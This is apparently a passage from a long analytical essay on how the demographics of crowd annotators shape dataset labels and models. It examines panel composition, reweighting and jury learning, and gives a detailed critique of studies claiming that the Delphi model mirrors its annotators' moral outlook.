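The same change in the pool shifts the probability of a given label by about nine percentage points, on average, when one annotator chooses it, and by 16 points when five annotators vote. With very many voters, the change reverses the label.

More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the two groups that condemn the act, and $w$ the share of the pool that belongs to A. The pool's rate, $wa + (1-w)b$, always lies between $a$ and $b$. With many voters, the gold label depends only on whether that rate is above one half, so changing the mix can change the label only if the groups fall on opposite sides of one half. In that case the label flips when A's share passes

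$$w^* = \frac{0.5 - b}{a - b}.$$

In the example, $w^*$ is two thirds. Raising B's share from 11% to 30% would not change the many-voter label, but raising it to 35% would flip it.

In a small panel, even a slight change in the mix of groups can change how likely each label is. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B condemn an act, the majority of a very large panel will condemn it whatever the mix. With only five people, the chance of a majority condemning it is 94% if all five are from A and 68% if all five are from B.

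A 30-point gap is also larger than most gaps researchers have measured. The difference of 0.30 standard deviations between Black and white annotators' ratings of anti-Black posts corresponds to rates of about 56% and 44% on an evenly balanced post. At those rates, moving from the 89/11 pool to the 60/40 pool lowers the five-person figure from 59% to 52%, a net change of six or seven labels per hundred such posts. The change would be smaller for posts on which most people agree.

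Most Social Chemistry labels come from one worker each, so the first row of the table applies to them. The workers were mostly recording someone else's judgment, and their traits hardly predicted their labels. A more varied pool would therefore probably have labelled the existing rules similarly, though it might have written different rules.

### Replacing one panel with another

A new panel will label some posts differently even if it comes from the same population. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect and the effect of changing the population. The researchers had five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the US label 1,580 posts as hateful or not, and took a majority vote for each country. Of these posts, 980 came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

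On average, the labels from two countries' panels differed on 21.2% of posts. When the researchers ignored nationality and repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the same 25 answers per post, the labels differed on about 19%.

This comparison somewhat understates the effect of country, because the random panels mixed all five nationalities. British and Australian panels agreed on 83.7% of posts, and two British panels would presumably agree at least that often. Panels from Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. Replacing a panel with a very different one therefore changes 26% of these labels, compared with perhaps 16% for a similar one. Singapore's annotators came from a different crowdsourcing platform than the others, which may explain part of their difference.

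Some of the disagreement came from differences in what people knew. One post from Singapore jokes about the repeal of "377A", a law against sex between men, and means little to someone who has never heard of it. Lee and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in 400 posts whose labels differed between countries, and attributed 44% to ambiguity, mostly sarcasm, and 38% to subjective reactions. These shares are rough because the two researchers who sorted the posts often disagreed before discussing them.

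One pool can also be stricter overall than another. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), a multilingual dataset of items that combine images and text, Chinese annotators labelled about 63% of items as hate speech and US annotators 51%. So at least 12% of the items must have different labels in the two countries.

The chance selection of annotators affects a label most when people are evenly divided on the item. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 safety ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of them, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. If 15 of 40 people call a conversation unsafe, most of a random five of them will call it unsafe 26% of the time. For such items, adding annotators does more to stabilize the label than changing who they are, although a large panel from a skewed pool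 will still give that pool's answer.

### Reweighting the annotators already in a dataset

Instead of recruiting new people, researchers can give some annotators' answers more weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow the method from survey research. An annotator in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

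where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the pool. To make non-white workers count for 40% of Social Chemistry, roughly their share of the US public, each would need a weight of $0.40/0.11 \approx 3.6$, and each white worker a weight of $0.60/0.89 \approx 0.67$.

The cost is precision. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of the same precision, is

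$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Weighting these 137 workers to match the population would give an effective sample size of about 74, assuming that everyone did the same amount of work. About 15 people would carry 40% of the total weight, so one of them with unusual views could noticeably shift the result.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method with simulated annotators of two types, each half of an imaginary population. The strict type was more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the lenient type less likely, by up to 30 percentage points. In one skewed dataset, each of 3,000 tweets had six answers from the lenient type and three from the strict type. The researchers corrected the imbalance by duplicating each strict answer. By the formula above, the resulting 12 answers are worth eight independent ones.

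A language model trained on skewed data gave probabilities further from the population's real split, and copying the answers fixed most of this. But the model's accuracy on yes/no labels hardly depended on the pool. That fits how majority votes work, since a shift in the rate changes a yes/no label only if it crosses the cut-off. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying did not help overall, though it seemed to help on tweets that had divided the original annotators. The simulation also favours the method, because its annotators differed only in group membership.

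Weighting works poorly when each item's label is decided by a separate vote. If 11% of a pool is non-white, 56% of random five-person panels have no non-white member whose answer could be weighted up. Another 35% have exactly one, whose weight of 3.6 exceeds the other four people's combined 2.7, so that person would decide the label alone. Where an item has only one annotator, as most do in Social Chemistry, weighting can increase the item's influence on a model but can't change its label.

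### Empty cells and untypical workers

Matching on several traits at once is harder still. Four age bands, five racial groups, four levels of education and four social classes make 320 combinations. The Social Chemistry pool has 137 workers, so at least 183 combinations have no workers, and these can't be weighted because $S_s$ is zero. If the traits were unrelated, the pool would contain on average 0.6 Black, working-class people with a bachelor's degree who were younger than 21 or older than 39.

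Survey researchers often avoid the problem by matching the total for each trait separately. This assumes that each trait has the same effect regardless of a person's other traits, for example that age makes the same difference among Black annotators as among white ones. The assumption is risky, because in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus age had opposite effects on liberals and conservatives.

Models can fill the gaps only by extrapolating. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict disagreement from a text and its annotators' traits, then tested it on invented annotators covering 28 combinations of gender and ethnicity. But at most six Social Chemistry workers were neither white nor Black, so predictions about Native Hawaiian annotators, for example, are based on almost no data.

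Weighting also can't correct for differences between a subgroup's crowd workers and the rest of that subgroup. In the invented example, suppose that 30% of group B's members condemn the act but 50% of its crowd workers do. The true rate in a population that is 60% A and 40% B is still 48%. The unweighted pool gives 59%, and weighting B up to 40% gives 56%, so about three quarters of the error remains. Eckman and colleagues also warn that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used are related to the labels, and that some annotators misreport their traits.

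*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that recruiting diverse annotators is not enough, because crowdworking platforms don't represent even the regions they recruit from, small panels often miss people with relevant experience, and majority voting discards less popular answers anyway.

### Pools recruited for balance

For the smaller DICES dataset, described in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed for a balanced pool of 120 US raters, with 10 from each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. They recruited 123 people, had them all rate the same 350 conversations, and later removed 19 for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast.

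Of the 104 raters who remained, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial, but 49 belonged to the youngest age group and only 27 to the oldest. The quality check had removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters.

These raters were balanced across groups of similar size, which helps in comparing the groups, but they were not representative of the US public. About a quarter were white, compared with about 62% of the public. Weighting the raters to match the public on that one trait would make estimates only about as precise as those from 58 people. A pool with groups in proportion to the population would be better for estimating what the public thinks.

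DICES can't directly show how balancing the rater pool changed the labels, because no skewed pool rated the same conversations under the same conditions. Its raters' majority label differed from a safety expert's on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. But experts differ from crowd workers in training as well as background, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of demographics. The researchers also report that raters in a diverse pool disagree much more, which they see as a challenge to the idea of a single gold label.

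D3CODE used looser quotas. In each of its eight regions, Davani and colleagues capped men, women, and people aged 18 to 30 at 60% of annotators each, and aimed for at least 15% aged 50 or over. They missed the last target in some regions, including sub-Saharan Africa, where only 10% were 50 or over. At least three people per region rated each item.

For some comments, the majority label differed by region. One such comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students. Most raters in the Arab world, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. Davani and colleagues present such cases as evidence that recruiting from particular regions could produce a thoroughly different dataset.

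These examples are weak evidence for that. The researchers picked them from about 4,500 items because the regions disagreed most about them, and a region's majority view can come from a panel of only three people. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majorities of eight such panels would still split four to four 27% of the time.

In a companion analysis of the same data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere to 1.19 in the Arab world, and the gaps persisted after the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status. Changing a pool's regional mix would therefore make the labels in a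 large dataset somewhat stricter or more lenient overall, but the label on a particular comment would depend much more on which individuals rated it.

### Disagreement without demographics

A claim about whose views a majority vote discards requires data on who the outvoted people are. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) makes such a claim about HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the only disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive".

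Muhumuza and colleagues infer that people set different thresholds for hate. They base this on the words annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. Most of these annotators were apparently responding to the same part of the post, which is reasonable evidence that they had read it properly.

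HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators, as the paper acknowledges, so the result isn't evidence about minority groups. "Minority" here means whoever was outvoted two to one, which could be a Muslim annotator judging an anti-Muslim post or someone who clicked the wrong button. The researchers accept that they can't separate cultural differences from personal ones, or either from noise, so the title's claim about minority values is untested. The dataset does record which annotator gave each label, so researchers could check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted on the same kinds of post, but they couldn't tell why.

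They also found that their standard model was right on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Two methods designed to preserve disagreement did not close the gap. Part of that gap is unavoidable. If two thirds of people would call a post offensive and one third would call it hateful, most of a random group of three annotators would choose "offensive" only 74% of the time. Even a model that always gave the public's most common answer would be marked wrong on about a quarter of such posts.

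### Alternatives to a single representative vote

The cheapest alternative is to publish everyone's answers, or at least their distribution. This doesn't correct a skewed pool. In the invented example, the published figure would still be 57% condemning, while the better mix gives 48%. But readers would see a close split instead of a firm verdict, and if the annotators' traits were included, they could reweight the answers themselves. The main drawbacks are the risk to privacy and the number of annotators needed. A share estimated from five people has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, compared with at most 11 for the 20 per item that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest.

 

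A related option is to publish a separate label for each demographic group. Xu and Jurgens describe a method, NUTMEG, that produces such labels and estimates how reliable annotators are. Users of the data then have to choose between the labels, and the labels for small groups come from few annotators.

Recording attitudes takes more of each annotator's time. D3CODE's moral questionnaire added 36 statements to a labelling task that took a median of 13 minutes. In the companion analysis, people who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the country's average had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues conclude that personal moral values matter far more than geography. The evidence for this is mixed, because the country coefficient was larger (0.27) but less certain, as expected with only 21 countries. The personal effect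 is also modest compared with the standard deviation of ratings within a region, which was 1.2 to 1.5 points. Attitude scores are still worth having, but they are hard to use for weighting because no census records how much the public values care or purity.

Jury learning lets the person who uses the model choose whose labels count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer sets the make-up of a 12-person jury by trait, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors among the 12. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. The make-up can depend on the topic, for example with more women for comments about women. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse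 a verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The original dataset's annotators were 74% white. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's non-white share, so about three quarters of their seats went to non-white jurors. The moderators mostly wanted equal representation across categories, which is very different from matching the makeup of the public.

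The juries changed 14% of classifications. But the comparison was again with a classifier that predicts one combined label, so some of the change may come from modelling annotators individually rather than from the make-up of the juries. A fairer test of make-up would compare these juries with ones run on the same system but drawn to match the dataset's original mix of annotators. The method also needs data on every annotator's traits, and it can't supply the views of people who were never recruited. Of the 11,262 annotators in the test data, only 54 were Hispanic conservative men.

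Recruiting the people a text targets gives them a say without requiring a huge general panel, and helps most when judging a post takes knowledge that outsiders lack. But these annotators then have to read abuse aimed at themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend this approach but say it requires at least fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. They also caution against treating a few recruits as spokespeople for a community. A team that recruits three gay annotators for each anti-gay post would still have to decide what to do when the annotators split two to one.

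## What Delphi learned from its annotators

Fraser and colleagues examined whether Delphi had learned the moral outlook of the Norm Bank annotators whose labels it was trained on. They gave it questionnaires that psychologists normally give to people, and concluded that its outputs mirror the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. They may be right about the resemblance, but the study can't show that the annotators caused it.

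### The model

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training a language model, T5-11B, on the Norm Bank. The model had already learned from a large body of web text and had extra training on commonsense questions. Given an action, Delphi outputs one of three classes (good, discretionary or bad) and a short comment. For "ignoring a phone call from my friend", the comment is "it's rude". If the friend is someone "with whom I just had a fight", it changes to "it's ok". Delphi's class matched the dataset's label for 80% of the Norm Bank examples held back from training.

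The Allen Institute released Delphi as a public web demo in October 2021, and people sent it over four million queries within about a year. Users quickly posted its worst outputs, and the team updated the software to stop the racist and sexist ones. Fraser and colleagues tested version 1.0.4 of this demo. They could enter queries and read the outputs, but not inspect or retrain the model.

### Three questionnaires for a model with three answers

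The Community, Autonomy, and Divinity Scale has 44 items about what makes an action right or wrong. It follows Richard Shweder's division of morality into personal rights and freedoms (autonomy), duties to a group (community) and purity or religious order (divinity). Fraser and colleagues also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

People answer these questionnaires on scales with six or seven steps, while Delphi has only three classes. To get finer scores, the researchers turned each item of the community, autonomy and divinity scale into ten prompts. A prompt earned one point if Delphi's output was what they would expect from someone who cares strongly about the ethic in question, and half a point if the output was neutral. These are the ten prompts for one divinity item, about actions that are religious traditions, with the wording shortened:

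| Prompt | Expected output | Delphi's output | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action on its own | Good | Neutral | 0.5 |
| It can never be wrong | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| It may be wrong | Disagree | Disagree | 1 |
| It may be right | Agree | Agree | 1 |
| It can never be right | Disagree | Disagree | 1 |
| Tradition should strongly influence moral judgement | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| Tradition should not influence moral judgement | Disagree | Agree | 0 |
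| Tradition is relevant to moral judgement | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| Tradition is not relevant to moral judgement | Disagree | Agree | 0 |
| Tradition is the most important factor | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

Delphi's score of 3.5 out of 10 is hard to interpret. Delphi output "disagree" for both the claim that such an action can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong. These outputs contradict each other, yet one of them earned a point. A consistent person who thought religious tradition had no bearing on morality would score 2.5, and a model that output "neutral" for everything would score 5.

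Another divinity item, about acting in accordance with the scriptures, scored 10 out of 10. Under the published scoring method, Delphi must have given the expected output for every prompt, presumably including the claim that scripture is the most important factor in moral judgement. Few young, liberal, highly educated Westerners would say that. The two items average 6.75, a moderate score that describes neither.

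The relevance half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire worked the same way. The other half consists of statements to accept or reject. In early tests, Delphi agreed with all 15 statements and with rewordings of them, and rejected almost all of the direct negations, so the researchers could not use its answers to compare foundations. They therefore added milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history" for "I am proud of my country's history". A foundation scored higher if Delphi consistently rejected these too.

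Differences between foundations in this half therefore depend on how Delphi processed words such as "rarely" and "sometimes". Delphi probably agreed with every original statement because it tended to accept anything phrased as a respectable rule. Its training would encourage that, since the yes/no part of the Norm Bank consists of rules to accept and flipped versions to reject. This explanation is more likely than a conservative outlook, although the agreement resembles the even pattern found among conservatives more than the liberal one.

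For the Oxford scale, the researchers turned each of the nine statements into an act and a failure to act, such as sacrificing your own leg to save another person's life and not sacrificing it.

### The results

Autonomy had the highest average score, followed by divinity and then community. Care and fairness scored above authority, purity and loyalty, with loyalty last. On the Oxford scale, Delphi approved of every act of impartial beneficence and no act of instrumental harm.

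Delphi classified most of the failures to act as discretionary. For example, it labeled torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but labeled not torturing the person as merely "expected". Fraser and colleagues suggest that these outputs fit the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The perfect score for impartial beneficence overstates how utilitarian Delphi's outputs were. In the original statement, a person is "morally required" to give up the leg. The reworded prompt only describes the sacrifice, which almost anyone could call good. Delphi's output for keeping the leg was "discretionary", whereas a strict utilitarian would call that wrong. Together, the two outputs fit the common belief that such a sacrifice is admirable but optional.

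### From the annotators to the model

Fraser and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The Norm Bank's annotators were generally young, white, college-educated and lower to middle class, and Mechanical Turk workers lean liberal.
2. Published studies link youth, education and liberal politics to less weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and link Democratic politics to support for impartial beneficence over instrumental harm.
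3. Delphi's outputs follow the same pattern, so Delphi's morality resembles that of the people who supplied most of its labels.

In the study's favour, the researchers stated their hypothesis in advance, so they did not pick the demographic group to fit the results. They also predicted that combining different annotators' views would make Delphi inconsistent, and it was.

The evidence about the annotators' politics is the weakest part of the argument. The study that introduced the Oxford scale found no relation between scores and age or education, so the match on utilitarianism depends entirely on the annotators being liberal. For the Social Chemistry workers, Fraser and colleagues had to rely on a general study of Mechanical Turk, which is a poor guide to any particular pool. The pool for the Social Bias Inference Corpus leaned liberal, but it supplied less than 2% of the examples.

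The published link with politics is fairly strong among white Americans, who made up most of the pool, but the link with age is usually too weak to matter here.

The match would not be very informative even if we had perfect information about the pool, because a politically balanced pool could have produced the same ranking. Suppose that liberals rate care and fairness at 4 and the other three foundations at 2, while conservatives rate all five at 3. If a share $L$ of the pool is liberal, care and fairness average $3 + L$ and the other foundations average $3 - L$, so care and fairness rank first whenever the pool includes any liberals. An even split gives averages of 3.5 and 2.5, and a pool that is 80% conservative gives 3.2 and 2.8.

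The size of the gap would therefore be better evidence of a pool's politics than the ranking is. But no people answered the reworded prompts, so Delphi's gap can't be compared with a human one. The autonomy result has the same problem, since Fraser and colleagues describe Americans in general, and younger ones in particular, as relying mainly on autonomy.

### Stories that did not fit

The researchers then gave Delphi short stories from psychological experiments, and used the questionnaire results to predict what it would output.

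| Stories | Expected | Delphi's output |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one worker instead of five | Not acceptable | "It's ok" |
| Pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley | Not acceptable | "It's not ok" |
| Eight other cases of sacrificing one person for the rest | Not acceptable | All wrong |
| Five harmless but disgusting acts, such as eating the family's dead dog | Not wrong | All wrong |
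| 16 breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad | Not wrong | 11 wrong, none discretionary |

The trolley outputs are the easiest to explain because people also tend to find pushing the man less acceptable than pulling the switch. Delphi's questionnaire scores, however, implied a different pattern of judgments. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the wording may matter too, because "push him" is more openly violent than "pull the switch".

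Delphi's responses to the disgusting acts count against the main conclusion. In the original experiment, people whose morality centred on autonomy rarely condemned these acts, and Delphi had scored highest on autonomy. If Delphi had learned its annotators' outlook, it should have condemned few of the acts. Instead, its outputs were closer to the judgments of people who rely on community or divinity.

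The breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a salad, suggest why. In an earlier study, 330 people aged 18 to 40 rated the wrongness of these acts at an average of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the Norm Bank's annotators were about the same age, so a model that reflected young adults' moral views should have rated these acts as barely wrong.

A better explanation is that the Norm Bank doesn't separate morals from manners. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, cleaning a toilet bowl with a shirt is "gross" and wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral is "inappropriate", and both belong to the same negative class as driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car. Talat and colleagues noticed that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is also "bad", although it is unwise rather than immoral. Delphi's negative output for eating the dog may therefore mean only that the act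 is disgusting. If so, the output results from how researchers designed the labels, and annotators of any age or politics might have produced it.

### Other possible causes

Most of the situations in the Norm Bank began as lines from Reddit or an advice column, where people mainly describe quarrels with friends, partners and relatives. Annotators reading about such quarrels have many chances to write about hurt feelings and unfair treatment, but few to write about patriotism or sacred things. Conservative annotators working from the same lines might also have produced mostly rules about care and fairness. Researchers could check this by counting how often Social Chemistry's workers selected each moral foundation.

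Delphi could also have learned moral views from web text before it was trained on the Norm Bank. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, although Jiang and colleagues did not specifically train it on other cultures. They also found that a smaller T5 model learned quickly from 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples. This could mean that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge.

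Their comparison with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, suggests that the Norm Bank contributed a lot as well. Without examples, GPT-3 chose the right class 42% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common class (41%). With 30 examples it reached 50%, while Delphi reached 80%. But these scores measure how well a model reproduces the Norm Bank's labels, including their mixture of morals and manners. The missing test is to give the same questionnaires to T5 without the Norm Bank training. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found a "moral direction" in the internal representations of ordinary language models, so such a model might already favour care over loyalty.

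The way training merges labels is another factor. Fraser and colleagues attribute the loss of minority views to combining annotators' answers into one gold label. For most of the Norm Bank there was nothing to combine, because one worker supplied each label. The merging happens later, as the training objective shows. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, assume that Delphi's developers minimised the usual cross-entropy loss. If a share $q$ of the labels for very similar actions is "bad", and the model gives "bad" a probability of $p$, the average loss is

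$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

This is smallest when $p = q$. If 55% of the labels for such actions are "bad", a well-trained model gives "bad" a probability of 55%. But a demo that shows only the likeliest class will output "bad" every time, which hides the other 45% of labels. Delphi's outputs consistently favor care over loyalty, but this could reflect only a small majority of the labels, so it doesn't show that the annotators strongly favored care.

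The updates to the demo are the clearest evidence that something other than the original annotators influenced Delphi's answers. For the input "Aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi output "It's murder", and version 1.0.4 output "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues describe the newer output as closer to the average American view, and certainly to the highly educated liberal one. The annotators of the five source datasets did not change between versions, so their demographics can't explain the change in output.

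For one such update, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three new annotators correct Delphi's answer to each. They then trained an improved model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank plus about 200,000 of these new answers. It is unclear whether version 1.0.4 already used Delphi+. If it did, Fraser and colleagues were partly testing the influence of annotators whom their demographic evidence doesn't cover.

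The team's test of Delphi+ also shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.30% of them, and Delphi+ rejected 0.68%. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the original Delphi rejected only 0.19%. Adding one word therefore reduced rejections more than the 200,000 new answers added for Delphi+ did. Some of the rejections may have reflected actual conditions, since people in North Korea lack many of these rights in practice. A questionnaire score for Delphi could similarly mix what people value with what usually happens.

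### What the caveat concedes

In their ethics statement, Fraser and colleagues write that they "relied on group-level statistics" about annotators, and that "individual morality is complex and shaped by personal factors" they did not consider. So they concede that they don't know what any annotator believed. They took the link between the annotators' traits and values from studies of other people.

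This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because the hypothesis is about the pool's average, not individuals. If the 137 Social Chemistry workers were a random draw from people of their age and education, chance would typically move their average on a moral scale by only about 0.09 standard deviations ($1/\sqrt{137}$). The greater risk is that self-selection and screening made them unrepresentative of that group.

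The caveat also omits politics, on which the match with the Oxford scale depends, from the group-level statistics it lists behind the argument, which are gender, age, education and socio-economic status. It also focuses on explaining the annotators' morality, but many of the labels record somebody else's judgement, so even complete information about every annotator's values would not show how much the labels reflect those values.

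### Averaging moral judgements

Even if Delphi reproduced the average view of its annotators, that view might not be worth following. In both versions of their critique, Talat and colleagues object to "the tyranny of the mean". They contrast morality with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check with a scale. Answers to moral questions can't be checked like this, so Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat them the same way.

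Jiang and colleagues use almost the same example to defend Delphi. If there are objective moral truths, they write, averaging many people's judgements may approach them, as averaging many guesses gets close to the number of marbles in a jar. If morality is a human construction, the average is a first approximation of what people have constructed. They take no position on which view is right.

The marble argument fails in an important case even if moral truths exist. Suppose that $n$ people's independent guesses have a variance of $\sigma^2$ and share an average error of $b$. The expected squared error of their mean is

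$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging over more annotators reduces the effect of personal quirks but not of shared prejudices. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could learn it as common sense. They also mention the historical cases of slavery and homophobia, where a survey at the time would have found wide support for views that most people now reject.

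Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so they think a model needs imposed principles of justice as well as opinions collected from people, a combination they trace to Rawls's later work. This is partly why they included the Social Bias Inference Corpus in the Norm Bank. But somebody has to choose the principles, and a model corrected this way no longer simply reflects its annotators' views.

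Talat and colleagues also object to the process. Societies revise their morals through argument, and people who disagree with a moral claim need to be able to challenge whoever made it. Nobody can challenge an average like that, because no single person holds it or answers for it. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". This objection applies to any pool of annotators, however representative, but it matters most if someone uses the model's outputs to make decisions.

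### The Delphi team's replies

In the 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinions and doesn't prescribe any. They compare it to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981 without endorsing the answers. They say people should not use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

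The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi's outputs looked like survey results. A survey reports what share of a named population holds a view. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without giving a share or a population, and a reader can easily take that as a verdict. Talat and colleagues go further, arguing that generating a moral judgement is always prescriptive. That seems too strong, because "about 70% of these annotators would call this wrong" is a description, and a model could be built to output it. Jiang and colleagues list such outputs among their goals for future work.

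Fraser and colleagues doubt that reporting the split would help a machine decide how to act. They point to a large online experiment about self-driving cars, in which most people preferred the car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. Hardly anyone would want to program that preference into a car.

The team also responds to the objection that a model can't learn from conflicting judgements without contradicting itself. They call this "philosophically mistaken", because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right that conflicting inputs don't rule out a consistent result, but they acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way these philosophers require. In one of their examples, practising the drums is "okay" at 12:15 pm and "rude" at 12:30 pm.

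The two sides are closer on the influence of annotators than their dispute suggests. The revised Delphi paper says that datasets may encode crowd workers' ideologies, and it cites the questionnaire study as follow-up work without contesting its findings. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

### Isolating the annotators' effect

Fraser and colleagues studied one model trained on one set of labels. To find out what the annotators contributed, researchers would have to change the annotators and keep everything else the same.

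Researchers could recruit 200 liberals and 200 conservatives with similar ages and education, and ask both groups for their own verdicts on the same actions. They would then train two copies of the same base model, one on each group's labels, with the same number of labels per action and the same method of combining them. They would give the questionnaires to both models and to the annotators. If the answers from the model trained on liberals' labels favoured care over loyalty more than the other model's answers did, and the annotators' answers differed in the same direction, the annotators' outlook would be the likely cause of the difference between the models.

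The two models would differ somewhat by chance, because no two groups of 200 people are identical and training involves randomness. The researchers should therefore split the 400 people into random halves many times, train a pair of models on each split and measure how much each pair differs. The difference between the liberal and conservative models should be larger than nearly all of these differences. Testing the base model before any moral training would show how much of the preference for care and fairness came from its pretraining text.

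To address the other explanations, the researchers could repeat the experiment with actions drawn from religious and military life and see whether the choice of texts matters more than the choice of annotators. They could also have the same people transcribe other people's judgements, as Social Chemistry's workers did. If the two models differed when annotators gave their own judgements but not when they transcribed other people's, the instruction to transcribe would have kept the annotators' politics out of the labels.

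Social Chemistry's existing labels can't replace this experiment because different workers wrote different rules. Models trained on two groups' rules would differ in their training texts as well as their annotators. But a worker's outlook may matter most when writing the rules, so a full experiment should also let each group write its own rules from the same source lines.

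## Whose values today's language models learn from human feedback

Delphi learned from labels that were nearly all judgments about people's conduct. A chatbot learns from several kinds of data in turn, most of which concern ordinary tasks such as fixing code or planning a trip, so its annotators' moral outlook is less likely to carry over to the model. Most research compares a model's answers with those of different groups to find the closest match. This is weak evidence of annotators' influence, because a model can resemble people who never labelled anything for it. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide stronger evidence because they trained the same models on different people's opinions.

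### Models that resemble some groups more than others

The early studies fairly consistently found that models matched some groups' views better than others'. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues found that scores from PerspectiveAPI, a commercial toxicity classifier, matched the ratings of annotators with some beliefs better than those of annotators with other beliefs. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy and others asked volunteers in 87 countries to judge actions and possibly hateful posts, and found that datasets and models agreed most with Western, white, younger and college-educated people. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and others gave models questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than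 its base models did.

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues ran a similar test on Social Chemistry in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025). They used 400 rules of thumb, each annotated by 50 workers from a pool of 100, and got the workers' demographics from Forbes. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, estimated what portion of people probably agree with each rule, which was one of the questions the workers had answered.

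For each rule, the researchers took a group's most common answer and measured how many steps it was from the model's answer on the five-option scale. If most women chose "75%–90%" and the model chose "50%", the distance was 1. They then averaged the distances over all the rules.

| Trait | Group closest to most models | Models closest to it | Annotators in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Never married | 11 of 11 | 56 |
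| Children | None | 11 of 11 | 64 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree | 9 of 11 | 62 |
| Age | 18–29 | 9 of 11 | 26 |
| Income | $75,000–100,000 | 8 of 11 | 15 |
| Gender | Women | 6 of 11 | 56 |

Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models align with younger, wealthier adults, but they report no significance tests, and group size could explain some of the differences in the table. One or two people can easily change the most common answer in a small group, which tends to increase that group's distance from any model. In four of the six rows, the closest group is also the largest.

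Chance might explain the results for age and income, but size can't. About half of the 100 workers judged each rule, so the answer for the $75,000–100,000 group typically came from seven or eight people. The researchers compared all 11 models with the same human answers, so a quirk in those answers would affect the results for most of the models at once. The question's format also mattered a great deal. When the researchers added a short description to each option, the average distance for Llama 3.1 8B grew by more than 1.6 steps.

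Even a solid result would be hard to interpret as a match in values, because the question was about other people's opinions. A model that estimates public agreement the way a 25-year-old does may simply have been trained on a lot of text by 25-year-olds.

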